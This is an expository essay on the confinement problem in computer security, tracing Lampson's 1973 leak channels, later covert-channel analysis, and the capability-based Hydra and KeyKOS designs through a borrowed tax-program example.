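# The confinement problem and capability-based solutions to it

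## What it means to confine a program, and what a capability is

The confinement problem is how to run an untrusted program on sensitive data without letting the program pass the data on. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem and gave its usual definition, which is to constrain a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. The paper considered shared computers, on which one user could run a proprietary program written by another. People still run strangers' software on private data, and AI agents now do too when they call third-party tools.

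Many proposed solutions are based on capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object that a program cannot forge and must hold to access the object. Capabilities limit what a program can access, while Lampson's definition of confinement concerns what it can transmit, and much of the difficulty comes from this difference.

### A salary file and a borrowed tax program

Suppose a small company uses another firm's program to work out how much tax to withhold from its employees each month. The company supplies a file of names and salaries, and the program returns a table of amounts and a bill. In Lampson's terms, the tax program is the service, the firm that wrote it is the service's owner, and the company is the customer, though strictly the customer is the program that calls the service, not the people who run it. The owner may want the salary data for itself, perhaps to sell to a recruiter.

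The tax program can harm the company in three ways. It can read data the company never gave it, such as the folder of employment contracts next to the salary file. Lampson thought that known techniques already prevented this well enough. It can also compute the tax wrongly. He saw no general technical remedy for that short of certifying the program, but the company at least has the wrong figures and can use them to claim restitution.

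The program can also leak the salaries. It computes every amount correctly and sends an ordinary bill, but gets a copy of the salaries to its owner. The company receives a correct table and has no reason to suspect anything. Lampson singled out leakage because the victim generally has no sign that it has happened, so a safeguard has to act before or during the run and can't rely on complaints and refunds, as it can for bad arithmetic.

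A real case comes close to the example. The Markup's *Tax Filing Websites Have Been Sending Users’ Financial Information to Facebook* (2022) reported that the large American filing services TaxAct, H&R Block and TaxSlayer were sending customers' data to Facebook's parent company through the Meta Pixel, tracking code that websites embed. TaxAct's site sent the filer's income, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, and the refund, rounded to the nearest hundred. A filer who checked the finished return would have found nothing wrong. The reporters found the transfers because volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied everything the pixel sent. They then confirmed the transfers by opening their own accounts and watching the network traffic.

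According to a congressional report described in The Markup's *Congressional Report Finds Meta and Tax Prep Companies Recklessly Shared Taxpayers’ Data* (2023), tax prep companies shared millions of taxpayers' data with Meta over a period of years. TaxSlayer said the report contained false or misleading statements, according to WHYY's *3 tax prep firms shared ‘extraordinarily sensitive’ data about taxpayers with Meta*.

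The case differs from Lampson's because the filers were using remote websites and had knowingly given their data to the filing services, from which it leaked to Meta. Nobody had tried to confine anything, so no confinement mechanism failed. Some of the leaking also does not look deliberate. H&R Block's page titles contained details about health savings accounts, and the pixel collects page titles by default. Ramsey Solutions, which ran a version of TaxSlayer's service, said it had not known that the pixel was collecting tax information. A program can therefore leak data without its owner planning it or even knowing about it. The case does support Lampson's point about evidence, since the leak was noticed only because someone monitored the network traffic.

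### A constraint on a run

Lampson wanted to be able to confine an arbitrary program, meaning that no program, however its author wrote it, should be able to leak while confined. Confinement is therefore a condition that someone imposes on a particular run, and the same tax program can run confined for one customer and unconfined for another. If the program must contact its owner before it starts, it will fail under confinement, which is acceptable. Inspecting the program's code is a different activity, closer to the certification Lampson mentioned for wrong results.

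Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gives nearly the same definition in plainer words. Confinement lets a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Lampson also noted the reverse problem, that the service may hold secrets the customer should not see, but he set it aside.

The two duties often apply at once. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, describe a medical study in which researchers run patient records through a statistics package from an outside supplier. The patients and researchers want a guarantee that the package will not leak the records, and the supplier wants some assurance that the researchers will not take the package's statistical database. The tax firm might want the same assurance about its tables.

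### The kernel and the trusted computing base

A process is a running program, together with its memory and the system's record of what it may use. Two customers who run the tax program at the same time have separate processes that run the same code. A program that Lampson calls the supervisor, and later writers mostly call the kernel, divides the machine among the processes, starts and stops them, and carries out requests such as opening a file. It can read everything, including the salary file. Lampson accepted that nobody can confine the supervisor and that the customer has to trust it, which to him meant believing that it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak them.

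Trust in this sense is a belief and may be mistaken. The trusted computing base is the code about which the customer must not be mistaken, because all of it has to work correctly for a given security property to hold. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes a base system, which creates the rules of permissible action, from the programs on top of it, which can act only within those rules. For the salary file, the trusted computing base includes the kernel and any ordinary program that handles the salaries and can send them out, such as a backup program that copies the company's disk to another site. It excludes the tax program, because confinement is meant to spare the customer from relying on that program's honesty.

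### A reference that also permits

*Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" in this sense to a 1966 design for a supervisor at MIT. The textbook *Capability-Based Computer Systems* describes a capability as a token or ticket that identifies one object and specifies the operations its holder may perform on that object. The object can be a file, a stretch of memory, a printer or another program. Each program has a list of capabilities, and to write to a file it gives the system the position of a capability in that list. That capability identifies the file and determines whether the program may write to it.

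None of this would protect anything if a program could make up a capability out of numbers. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, a section of Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, shows one way for the hardware to prevent it:

- Every word of memory has one extra bit, the tag. If the tag is on, the word is a capability; if it is off, the word is ordinary data.
- To use an object, a program must first load a capability into a special register, and the load instruction accepts only words whose tag is on.
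- One instruction copies a capability from the register back to memory with the tag on. Every other instruction that writes to memory turns the tag off.

A program can copy capabilities it already has and store them where it likes. If it writes a capability's bit pattern by ordinary means, the resulting word has its tag off and can't be used for access. Other systems keep capability lists inside the kernel, where programs cannot write.

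Miller and Shapiro show the effect of joining the name to the permission by comparing two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names as text and has to open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file its user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files first and passes them to `cat`. Those two open files are all `cat` needs to do the job, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with all the user's powers. Similarly, if a company gives the tax program only the text "salaries.csv", it must also let the program search the disk. If it gives the program a capability for the salary file instead, the program needs nothing else except somewhere to put the table.

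An access control list keeps permissions with the object instead. Each file carries a list of who may use it, and the system looks for the requester on that list. A program can then name any file and try to open it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that in practice these lists record user accounts, not individual running programs. The tax program could therefore read whatever the person who started it may read.

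A program can cause effects beyond those its own capabilities directly allow. Suppose the tax program has no capability for the employment contracts, but it can send requests to a payroll program that has one, and the payroll program replies with copies. The tax program can then read what the contracts say. Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do directly and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through other programs that respond to it. *Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" more narrowly, for a subject's ability to access a resource. The wider sense matters for confinement because an owner can also receive the salaries through an intermediary.

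### How a capability gets from one program to another

In this example, three programs run on one machine. Payroll belongs to the company, Tax is the borrowed program, and Collector is what the owner of Tax has left running to pick up whatever it can. An arrow from a program to something means that the program holds a capability for it. At the start, Payroll has one arrow to Tax and one to the salary file, and there are no other arrows.

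Payroll has arrows to Tax and to the salary file, so it can send Tax a message containing a capability for the file. When the message arrives, the diagram gains an arrow from Tax to the file. To leak the salaries, Tax would have to send Collector either that capability or a copy of the figures, but it has no arrow to Collector. Payroll cannot give Tax one by mistake, because it has no capability for Collector either. Tax cannot get around this by starting a new program, because a new program begins with only the capabilities its creator gives it.

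A message can never join two parts of the diagram that had no connection, a rule Miller and Shapiro phrase as "only connectivity begets connectivity". A message can create an arrow from B to C only if some program A already has an arrow to B and either has an arrow to C or is itself C. In both cases B and C were already connected, ignoring the direction of the arrows. So if Tax and Collector start in separate parts, they stay separate however long they run and whatever their code does.

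The direction of the arrows doesn't matter here because data can flow either way along them. If Collector had an arrow to Tax, it could call Tax and receive the salaries in the reply, or send Tax a capability for a file that both could then use. A customer therefore has to check who can reach the service as well as whom the service can reach. In Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, the same requirement extends outside the machine. A user, Doe, can pass a capability to another user, Smith, only through a piece of memory that both can already reach. To pick the right piece, Doe must have learned Smith's name in some other way, perhaps because Smith shouted it down the hall.

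On a real machine, Tax and Collector will probably both hold capabilities for some common service, such as file storage, and the diagram then connects them. Miller and Shapiro observe that a bound calculated from the arrows alone gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Turning a "maybe" into a "no" requires knowing how the shared service behaves, for instance that it never gives one client's files to another. The customer then relies on that service too, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

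Researchers disagree about how useful the rule is. Myers and Liskov say that capabilities and access control lists both help to prevent the release of information but do not control where it goes afterwards. For example, a program's permission to read the salaries does not restrict what it does with them. Miller and Shapiro reply to a related charge, that capabilities leave the spread of access to the discretion of whoever holds them. In their model, Payroll can give Tax access to something only if Payroll itself can reach Tax, so the existing connections also restrict the holder. That seems right for messages. But the model covers only what they call overt causation, meaning effects that travel by messages, and explicitly excludes covert and side channels. A program can signal by slowing the machine down, one of Lampson's own examples, without any connection to the program that notices.

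### What kinds of evidence there are

Claims about confinement rest on six kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. An argument from examples can show that a particular path for data exists, but not that the list of paths is complete, which is why Lampson called his own case a "plausibility argument". Building a system, as the makers of KeyKOS did with its factory, shows that programmers can implement a design and that people can get work done on it. A proof covers every program and every sequence of steps, but within a mathematical model that the real machine may not match. Measurement establishes how many bits per second a known channel carries on particular hardware. Controlled experiments, in which researchers deliberately attack a confined program, show which of the attacks they tried succeed and which defense changed the outcome. Field reports such as The Markup's show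 that a leak happened in ordinary use, but they are a poor guide to how often leaks happen, because unnoticed leaks go unreported.

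## Argument from examples: Lampson's 1973 note and the channels it names

Lampson's note is three pages long and contains no theorem, measurement or experiment. It lists seven ways, numbered 0 to 6, that a service could leak a customer's data to the service's owner. It then proposes rules to stop these leaks, but their effectiveness depends on how complete the list is.

### Seven ways to get the salaries out

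The first four leaks use ordinary facilities for storing or sending data. The tax program could remember the salaries and return them the next time its owner calls it (leak 0). It could write them to a permanent file in the owner's directory, for the owner to collect later (leak 1). It could also write them to a temporary file and give the owner access (leak 2). An owner who checks often enough can read that file before the program finishes and the system deletes it, and banning temporary files would be unreasonable because ordinary programs need scratch space. Finally, the program could send a message to a process the owner has left running (leak 3).

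Leak 4 is the bill. The owner has to receive a copy of it, so the program can encode data in the amount. Suppose the customer would accept any amount from $100.00 to $110.23 without comment. That range contains 1,024 amounts, so the choice of one conveys ten bits, enough to give a salary of up to about a million dollars to the nearest thousand. The owner would get one employee's salary with each month's bill. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. In a variant, the owner pays for the computer time the program uses, so the program can encode data in the amount of time and the owner can read it from his own account. Charging the customer for the time instead prevents this.

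Leak 5, covered in the next subsection, uses the system's rules about who may open a file and when. In leak 6, the program varies its load on the machine, for example by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, or by changing how often it makes the system fetch pages of memory from disk. Another program running at the same time can observe the resulting changes in performance. Other users' work adds noise, but codes from information theory can carry a message reliably through a noisy channel. They work as long as the program has any effect on performance, though the data rate may be very low. Lampson credited leaks 5 and 6 to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

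### One bit through three files

Many systems have interlocks, which stop one program from opening a file for reading while another has it open for writing, and vice versa, so that no program reads a half-finished update. The tax program has an innocent reason to read files that its owner, the tax firm, can write, because the firm has to update its withholding tables whenever the law changes. Suppose there are three such files, which Lampson called `data`, `sendclock` and `receiveclock`. The tax program (Tax) may only read them, while the owner's waiting process (Collector) may write them.

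Each file works as a switch, without either program reading its contents. A program sets the switch to true by opening the file and to false by closing it. The other program tests the switch by trying to open the file. The switch is true if the attempt fails and false if it succeeds, in which case the tester closes the file again at once. Because a test briefly holds the file open, a program setting a switch to true may have to try more than once.

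All three files start closed. One bit then crosses as follows:

1. Tax opens `data` if the bit is 1 and leaves it closed if the bit is 0. It then opens `sendclock`.
2. Collector has been testing `sendclock` over and over. When the test comes out true, Collector tests `data`, records the answer as the bit, and opens `receiveclock`.
3. Tax has been testing `receiveclock`. When that comes out true, Tax closes `sendclock`.
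4. Collector finds `sendclock` closed and closes `receiveclock`.
5. Tax finds `receiveclock` closed and can start on the next bit.

The two clock files keep the programs in step. Collector needs `sendclock` to distinguish two 1s in a row from a single long one. Without `receiveclock`, Tax might change `data` before Collector had tested it, so this form of the interlock leak also needs a signal from Collector into the confined program. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for vendors and evaluators of computers for the American military, describes the same arrangement in general terms, with one variable for the data and two for synchronization, one in each direction.

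Tax passes every permission check and never writes anything. It needs only a read-only capability for each of the three files. In the arrow diagrams of the previous section, Tax and Collector both have arrows to the same files, so the connectivity rule returns a "maybe" for this leak. Unlike this leak, the load leak doesn't require a shared file.

Lampson proposed a repair for the interlock leak. When someone tries to write a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor gives the confined program a copy to continue reading and lets the writer proceed with no sign that anyone was reading. Collector's test of `sendclock` would then always be false, and the exchange would never get past its first step.

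### The rules, and the leaks that make them necessary

The first requirement is that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it cannot keep information within itself between calls. This prevents leak 0. In the programming language ALGOL, a procedure is memoryless if none of its own variables keep their values between calls and it uses no variables from outside itself. Lampson thought that the requirement was easy to enforce in most existing systems, but the designers of KeyKOS later rejected the requirement.

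Total isolation is enough to confine a memoryless program. A totally isolated program makes no calls on any other program, where a call is any transfer of control that the program causes. Lampson immediately dismissed this rule as impractical. Opening a file is a call on the supervisor, and the interlock leak shows that even this harmless-looking call can carry data. A program that requests nothing still causes transfers of control, as in the load leak, whenever the system fetches a page for it from disk or gives the processor to another program. A program could therefore hardly run on a shared computer without breaking the rule.

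Transitivity lets a confined program call other programs again, but any that the customer does not trust must also run confined. The tax program may call a third firm's date library, for instance, if the library and anything untrusted it calls are confined too. If every program in the chain is confined, none of them can leak. The chain ends at the supervisor, which the customer has to trust.

A supervisor that deserves trust must block every channel that runs through it, so whoever writes it must list them all. Lampson thought their number was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite".

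His next rule, masking, deals with the bill and the load. The caller must determine everything that the confined program puts into such channels. The customer therefore determines the bill, as in industrial purchasing, though Lampson admitted that this seems absurd at first sight. The tax firm publishes a price, say $2 per employee. A company with 40 employees sends an order for $80, and the service may reject the call. A trusted intermediary could even compute the amount from a published formula. The bill still reveals that the company has 40 employees, but the company knows the bill reveals this, and the tax program did not set the amount.

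The note does not discuss how the right to reject a call could leak information. If the tax program could look at the salaries before rejecting a call, and the owner could see which calls it rejected, each call would leak one bit. To prevent this, the program would have to decide from the order alone.

A customer can write a bill but has no direct control over how heavily the tax program uses the disk. The enforcement rule therefore requires the supervisor to make the program's load match what the caller specified. Suppose the caller specifies ten seconds of processor time and 200 disk reads at even intervals. If the program runs ahead of that schedule, the supervisor slows it down. If it reads the disk less often, the supervisor adds spurious reads to make up the difference. Lampson called this conceptually straightforward but warned that the overhead might be high.

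Lampson also allowed a less demanding option, in which the supervisor bounds the capacity of the covert channels for a customer who can accept some leakage. Closing the load leak completely would mean making the machine's observable behavior the same for every possible salary file, because any effect above zero can eventually carry a message. A bound only has to make the channel slow. Any whole-dollar salary up to $131,071 fits in seventeen bits, so 40 salaries take 680 bits. Sending them at one bit a minute would take more than eleven hours, and the monthly run may last only a minute. However, limiting the rate does not limit the total leaked over many runs. The tax program could use the date, which a payroll program needs anyway, to choose a different bit to send each month. Its owner would have one complete salary after seventeen months.

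### Three classes, and a term that changed its meaning

Lampson sorted the channels into three classes. Storage channels use anything the supervisor keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to have, such as the bill. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the system load. By this classification, all the leaks except the bill and the load use storage. The interlock leak does so because the supervisor records whether a file is open, Tax can change that state, and Collector can detect it.

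The note applies masking and enforcement only to legitimate and covert channels, and has no comparable rule for storage channels. Lampson thought fairly straightforward techniques would be enough for these, such as copying the file in the interlock case. He saw the main difficulty as identifying every kind of storage that a supervisor implements, and he did not consider them further.

By 1983 the meaning of "covert" had changed. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, published that year, divides channels by the kind of object that carries the data, and a footnote acknowledges that its definition differs from Lampson's. An overt channel uses an object normally regarded as a data container, such as a file, a buffer or an input/output device. A covert channel uses something else, such as a file lock, a device-busy flag or the passing of time. In Kemmerer's account, the system's access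 control policy governs overt channels, while covert channels need a separate analysis.

Kemmerer then divided covert channels into two kinds. In a storage channel, the sender alters some item and the receiver detects the altered value. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long the receiver has to wait for something, and the receiver needs a clock to detect the change. The table applies these definitions to the seven leaks.

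| Leak | Class in Lampson | Class under Kemmerer's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Memory | Storage | Overt |
| 1. Permanent file | Storage | Overt |
| 2. Temporary file | Storage | Overt |
| 3. Message | Storage | Overt |
| 4. Bill | Legitimate | Overt, with a hidden message |
| 5. File interlocks | Storage | Covert (storage) |
| 6. System load | Covert | Covert (timing) |

The classification of the interlock leak has changed since 1973. A Multics Technical Bulletin, written for a time-sharing system with military-style classification, calls it a "classic example" of a covert channel that works through storage. The term "storage channel" has also narrowed. In 1973 it included an ordinary file in the owner's directory, but later usage excludes this. The meaning of a claim that a system has closed its storage channels therefore depends on which definition the writer is using.

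In its guide, the National Computer Security Center lists five later definitions of a covert channel. The American military's evaluation standard defined it as a channel that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. By that definition, the same path can be covert under one policy and authorized under another. If the company's own program, Payroll, detects that the tax program is slowing the machine down, nothing has leaked, because Payroll is allowed to read the salaries anyway. The center also argues that covert channels are irrelevant where users may pass on data at their discretion, because a malicious program acting for a user can simply release the data through a file or a message.

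The division between storage and timing channels also proved unstable. In the interlock leak, the two programs could do without `sendclock` and `receiveclock` if they followed a schedule in which Tax sets `data` at the start of every second and Collector tests it half a second later. The same file lock would still carry the bit, but because a clock would now sequence the operations, the storage channel would become a timing channel by the guide's criterion. The guide acknowledges that the two are not fundamentally distinct in theory and keeps both terms only for consistency with the military standard. Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, had already questioned the division and discussed channels that have aspects of both.

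The terms remained unclear. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, a short and mostly humorous retrospective, Millen writes that people now use "covert" for both storage and timing channels, which would reflect an advanced understanding "if we could figure out the difference" between them. The literature had classified the disk-arm channel, for example, as a timing channel with a storage exploitation. Millen places Lampson's legitimate channels under the newer term "information hiding", where two parties are allowed to communicate and hide additional information in what they send, for instance in the two lowest-order bits of each pixel in a picture. The bill is another example. But researchers who hid data in the headers of network messages called this a network covert channel, mostly because the term "information hiding" did not yet exist.

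Lampson's later usage stayed closer to his original sense than to Kemmerer's. His 2015 slides, *Perspectives on Security*, give timing, radiation and power as examples of "covert (side) channels" and do not mention file locks.

### Lipner's policy on writes, and the price of hiding time

The note gave no general rule for storage, but Lipner supplied one in 1975 in *Comment on the Confinement Problem*. He proposed proving that an operating system prevents borrowed programs from writing to storage in violation of a formally stated security policy. The policy came from the Bell-LaPadula model of military classification, whose "*-property" forbids a program that can read classified data from writing anything at a lower classification. Suppose the company classifies the salary file and the tax program's owner has no clearance for it. Anything the program writes must then carry at least the same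 classification, so the owner cannot read it. This applies to permanent files, temporary files and messages alike, without anyone having to judge them one by one.

The policy protects only what the system treats as an object with a classification. Lipner thought identifying all the objects was difficult but possible, according to a Purdue University lecture, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*. Millen gives a reason for doubt from early in his career. He had just finished proving that an experimental kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model when its designer, Lee Schiller, explained that a highly classified process could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota, because the lower process could detect that the space was gone. This channel did not contradict the proof because the model did not account for the quota.

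The National Computer Security Center describes a similar case in systems modeled on Unix, where a user cannot remove a directory that still has files in it. A highly classified process puts a file into a highly classified directory, or takes it out. A process at a lower classification then tries to remove the directory and reads one bit from whether the attempt fails. Multics lets users remove a directory together with its contents, so it does not have this channel. Two systems can therefore enforce the same policy on writes and still differ in their channels because of how one command handles a non-empty directory.

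The proposal also drew a quick reply from Saltzer, who had co-written the 1975 tutorial. Lipner had written that either the *-property or a second rule, the high-water mark, could solve the problem for storage. Under the high-water mark, every new object gets the classification of the most sensitive thing its creator has read. In an informal working paper, *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Saltzer (1975) pointed out that this rule can itself open a channel. If less classified programs can detect that an object exists, a confined program can send a ten-bit message, as much as the bill in the earlier example, by choosing how many objects to create, from 0 to 1,023. Saltzer thought the *-property avoided this problem because it appears to prohibit creating objects in a way that others can detect, and he suggested renaming it the "confinement property".

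The load leak needs a different remedy, because the tax program writes nothing that a policy could classify. Collector detects the load by noticing that its own work takes longer. Lipner's scheme, as the *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* lecture presents it, was to give each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. If Collector's clock counts only Collector's own instructions, a million instructions always take the same time, however busy Tax keeps the machine. But the owner can still sit at a terminal with a wristwatch and time how long Collector takes to print its next line. To prevent this, the machine would have to give Collector the same share of its resources whether or not anyone else was using the rest, and leave the unused part idle.

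Lipner concluded that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little effect on its efficiency, but that closing the covert channels (in the 1973 sense) seemed to bring a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" and might well be impossible where programs share physical resources. His optimism about storage channels has not been borne out in practice. Researchers have long studied policies that classify data and control where it flows, but Lampson wrote in the slides for his 2015 talk that "so far, none of this has been practical".

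### Whether the list is complete

Lampson gave the interlock leak in enough detail for a programmer to try it, but his "plausibility argument" also assumes that the list covers every kind of path. He doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so he chose examples to cover every possibility he could think of and treated them as sufficient. (He wrote of six examples, presumably because the ban on memory had already taken care of leak 0.)

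His three classes have lasted better than his examples. The disk quota and the count of objects are both records that the supervisor keeps, so they count as storage in his sense even though neither was on his list. This supports the classes less than it seems to, because the covert class includes anything that nobody intended as a channel, and almost any new discovery will fit. The supervisor's author also cannot work out from the classes what to block. Masking requires the caller to specify the program's inputs to the covert channels, and a caller cannot specify an input to a channel that nobody has noticed. The radiation and power on Lampson's 2015 slide are a further problem because someone outside the computer can measure them, whereas in every 1973 leak the data reach the owner through a program, a file or a bill.

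Kemmerer tried to make the search systematic. In his method, the analyst draws a table with a row for every attribute of every shared resource and a column for every operation. Each cell records whether the operation reads the attribute (R), modifies it (M) or both. In his sample system, opening a file for reading adds the process to the file's "in-use set", and a separate operation lets any process with write access check whether that set is empty. The row for the in-use set therefore has an M in one column and an R in another, so the analyst can find the interlock leak without having to think of it first. The analyst also adds indirect reads. If logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, an operation that reads the list may reveal something about the passwords.

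A row with both letters is only a candidate. For a storage channel, sender and receiver must both have access to the attribute, the sender must be able to change it, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. They also need a way to start and stay in step, which `sendclock` and `receiveclock` provide. The table helps analysts discard attributes that fail the first three conditions, but finding a scenario that meets the last one "requires imagination and insight", as Kemmerer put it. He claimed only that his method increases assurance, not that it guarantees a complete list. He also warned that a table based on a written description or a formal specification cannot uncover every channel, so analysts must repeat the work on the code.

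Wray (1992) gives a method for constructing all channels with timing characteristics and argues that, together with Kemmerer's, it can construct every channel in a computer system. But Kemmerer's method depends on someone having listed every shared resource, and it assumes a single processor on which only one process is active at a time. When several processors share a memory bus, one process can signal to another by using or not using memory at agreed moments, while the other measures how long its own memory accesses take. The National Computer Security Center expects such channels in any multiprocessor machine, whatever security policy the machine enforces, and notes that giving each processor its own cache does not remove them.

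## A system in commercial use: the KeyKOS factory

KeyKOS was a capability-based operating system that Tymshare, an American time-sharing company, developed for its own commercial service. Its designers wanted customers to be able to run one another's programs without trusting them, so they built the factory, a trusted object that creates instances of an untrusted program and can report whether those instances would have any connection to the outside. Hydra, an earlier research system at Carnegie-Mellon University, had confined borrowed programs by a simpler method.

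### Hydra: removing the right to modify

In Hydra, a procedure was an object with its own list of capabilities. Each call created a new running copy, which received the procedure's own capabilities and any that the caller passed as arguments. Every capability carried a set of rights. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) showed how one of these, the modify right, could confine a procedure. Any operation that changed an object required the modify right as well as a more specific one, such as the right to write data.

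Their example is also a tax program. A user called Nelson wants it to fill in his tax form, but the program may share a mailbox object with a spy. Before calling the program, Nelson removes the modify right from his capability for it. Hydra then removes the modify right from every capability the running copy inherits, including the one for the mailbox. Hydra doesn't change the capabilities Nelson passes as arguments, so the program can write the finished form into his own object. It can also create new objects and write to those, but it cannot give the spy a capability for them.

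Nelson doesn't have to know anything about the program's code or what capabilities it holds. If the program calls another procedure from its own list, that procedure runs confined too, as Lampson's transitivity rule requires. Hydra relaxed this rule only for a procedure that Nelson passes as an argument, which can run unconfined because he vouched for it by passing it.

The method also blocks harmless writing. A confined program cannot add to its own log, count its runs, or send its owner a bill. Cohen and Jefferson left billing unsolved, so the customer had to choose between a fixed price and the risk that the bill would leak data. They also conceded that a confined program could signal through its pattern of memory use. Calls between procedures were also slow, so programmers mostly used them where they needed the protection or where the routine was large. Almes and Robertson later said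 that the file system they presented in *An Extensible File System for HYDRA* (1978) offered its users a practical solution to the confinement problem.

### Pages, nodes and sense keys

KeyKOS calls its capabilities keys. It stores only data and program code in pages of 4,096 bytes, and only keys in nodes, which have sixteen slots each. A running program refers to a key by its slot number, and the kernel looks up the key. If the program writes a key's bit pattern into a page, those bits are ordinary data and cannot be used as a key. KeyKOS therefore needs no tag bits in the hardware. The separation also makes programs easier to audit, because all of a program's keys are in nodes.

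Programs get their pages and nodes from space banks. Each bank tracks everything it has given out and can reclaim it all in one operation. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues (1986), in *Security in KeyKOS*, explain that the system's official banks are trusted to give out each page or node only once. They also note that no user can see how much storage the whole system has left. Hiding this total removes the simplest form of the disk-quota channel that Schiller described to Millen. The channel could presumably return if two banks drew on the same parent bank and the parent ran out. KeyKOS allocates processor time in a similar way, through objects called meters that count down as a program runs.

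The owner of a service often wants the service to read data that the owner maintains, such as the tax firm's withholding tables. Suppose the tables fill many pages, linked by a tree of nodes. If a program had a key that only let it fetch keys from the top node, it could still fetch a full-strength key to a lower node and use that to change the tree. A sense key prevents this by weakening every key the program fetches through it. A key to a page becomes read-only, a key to a node becomes another sense key, and a key that could send a message to another program becomes a null key, which gives no access.

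A program in KeyKOS can send a message just by reading memory. A region of memory may have a keeper, a program that the kernel calls when another program reads a part that isn't there yet. If the tax firm wrote the keeper, the tax program could signal to it by choosing which missing parts to read. The read-only version of such a region therefore also blocks calls to its keeper.

*KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy 1985) states that, to the designers' knowledge, no earlier capability system had a read-only key to a whole structure, but Hydra had something close to one. When a Hydra program loaded a capability through one that lacked the modify right, the loaded capability also lacked that right, and this held at every level of a structure. Hydra let the reader call, in confined form, any programs found inside the structure, while a KeyKOS sense key did not let the reader call them at all.

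### How an owner builds a factory and a customer checks it

The patent on the factory, filed in December 1983, gives the most detailed account of how it works. According to Google Patents' *Computer security system*, an owner starts by asking a trusted program, the factory creator, for an empty factory. The owner receives a builder's key and uses it to install the program and any keys that each instance should have. Each key goes in under one of three descriptions:

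- A sensory key cannot write or transmit anything. Sense keys and read-only page keys are the main examples. The factory tests the key and refuses it if the description is false.
- A requestor's key lets its holder order instances from another factory. The factory checks that the key really belongs to a factory.
- Any other key is a hole, because an instance might be able to send information out through it.

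The owner then seals the factory and receives a requestor's key to give to customers. After sealing, nobody can add a hole. In the patent's basic version, the owner can still replace the program, but this does not weaken confinement because the factory checks only the connections that an instance will start with, not the program's code.

A customer who receives a requestor's key cannot assume that it belongs to a real factory. It could belong to a program the owner uses to imitate a factory and always report that it has no holes. The customer therefore creates a reference factory through the same trusted factory creator, installs in it only the holes he is willing to accept, and passes it the suspect key. The reference factory returns 0 if the suspect factory has no holes beyond those in the reference, 1 if it has any other hole, and 2 if the key does not belong to a factory.

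A factory can include other factories. If the tax program uses a third firm's date library, the tax firm can install a requestor's key to the library's factory, and the tax factory adds the library's holes to its own list. The library's factory is already sealed, so its list can't grow later. This is another form of Lampson's transitivity rule, with the checking done before the program runs.

### The salary file with a clean factory

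With a clean factory, Payroll's monthly run of Tax goes as follows:

1. The tax firm installs its program and a sense key to its withholding tables, seals the factory, and gives the company a requestor's key.
2. Payroll creates a reference factory with no holes and passes it the tax firm's key. The reference factory returns 0.
3. Payroll calls the tax firm's factory and supplies keys to the company's own space bank and meter. The factory buys nodes from that bank, builds a new instance of Tax from them, and starts it. The instance replies with a key to itself.
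4. Payroll uses that key to send the salaries, and Tax returns the table of amounts.

Tax now holds the salaries and may run any code the tax firm chose. It has the sense key to the tables, the keys that Payroll supplied, a key for replying to Payroll, and a few keys to itself and to trusted system programs. None of these keys lets it send a message to Collector, the tax firm's waiting program. Collector has no key to Tax either, because Tax did not exist until Payroll requested it, and only Payroll received a key to it. Neither program can therefore reach the other, as the connectivity rule requires.

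Tax can also keep the salaries for next month's run, perhaps to find employees whose pay has changed. Lampson's rules would have forbidden this because they require a confined program to be memoryless. In KeyKOS the memory belongs to one instance that only the company can call, and it occupies storage from the company's bank, so the company can destroy it at any time. The company also pays for the processor time through its own meter, which closes the form of the billing leak that uses processor time.

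### The salary file with a hidden key

In an example from Rajunas and colleagues, the tax firm instead wants every instance of Tax to have a key to the firm's own space bank. An instance could buy pages from that bank and copy the salaries into them, and the firm would own those pages because storage belongs to whoever owns the bank it came from. Even the number of pages could carry a message, because a bank can measure how much storage its customers use.

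The firm must first get the bank key past the factory, and the obvious ways of doing so fail. If it describes the key as sensory, the factory tests the key and refuses it. If it stores the key in a node and installs a sense key to that node, Tax will fetch only a null key. If it copies the key's bits into the program's data, Tax will have only a number, which gives no access to the bank. The firm could put the key into a second factory and install a requestor's key to that factory in the first, but the hole would then appear on the first factory's list as well.

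So the firm has to install the bank key openly as a hole. When Payroll passes the requestor's key to its reference factory, the factory returns 1, so Payroll does not order an instance and the salaries never leave Payroll. Hydra would have run the same program with its capabilities weakened. KeyKOS leaves the program's keys unchanged and warns the customer in advance. This is less convenient for a customer who needs the program, but it makes it possible to allow some exceptions.

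### Permitted holes, and the owner's secrets

KeyKOS's designers call an instance discreet if it has no non-sensory keys to the outside except those that someone has audited. Discretion depends on the instance's connections, so the same tax program would be discreet if it came from the clean factory but not if it came from the one with the bank key.

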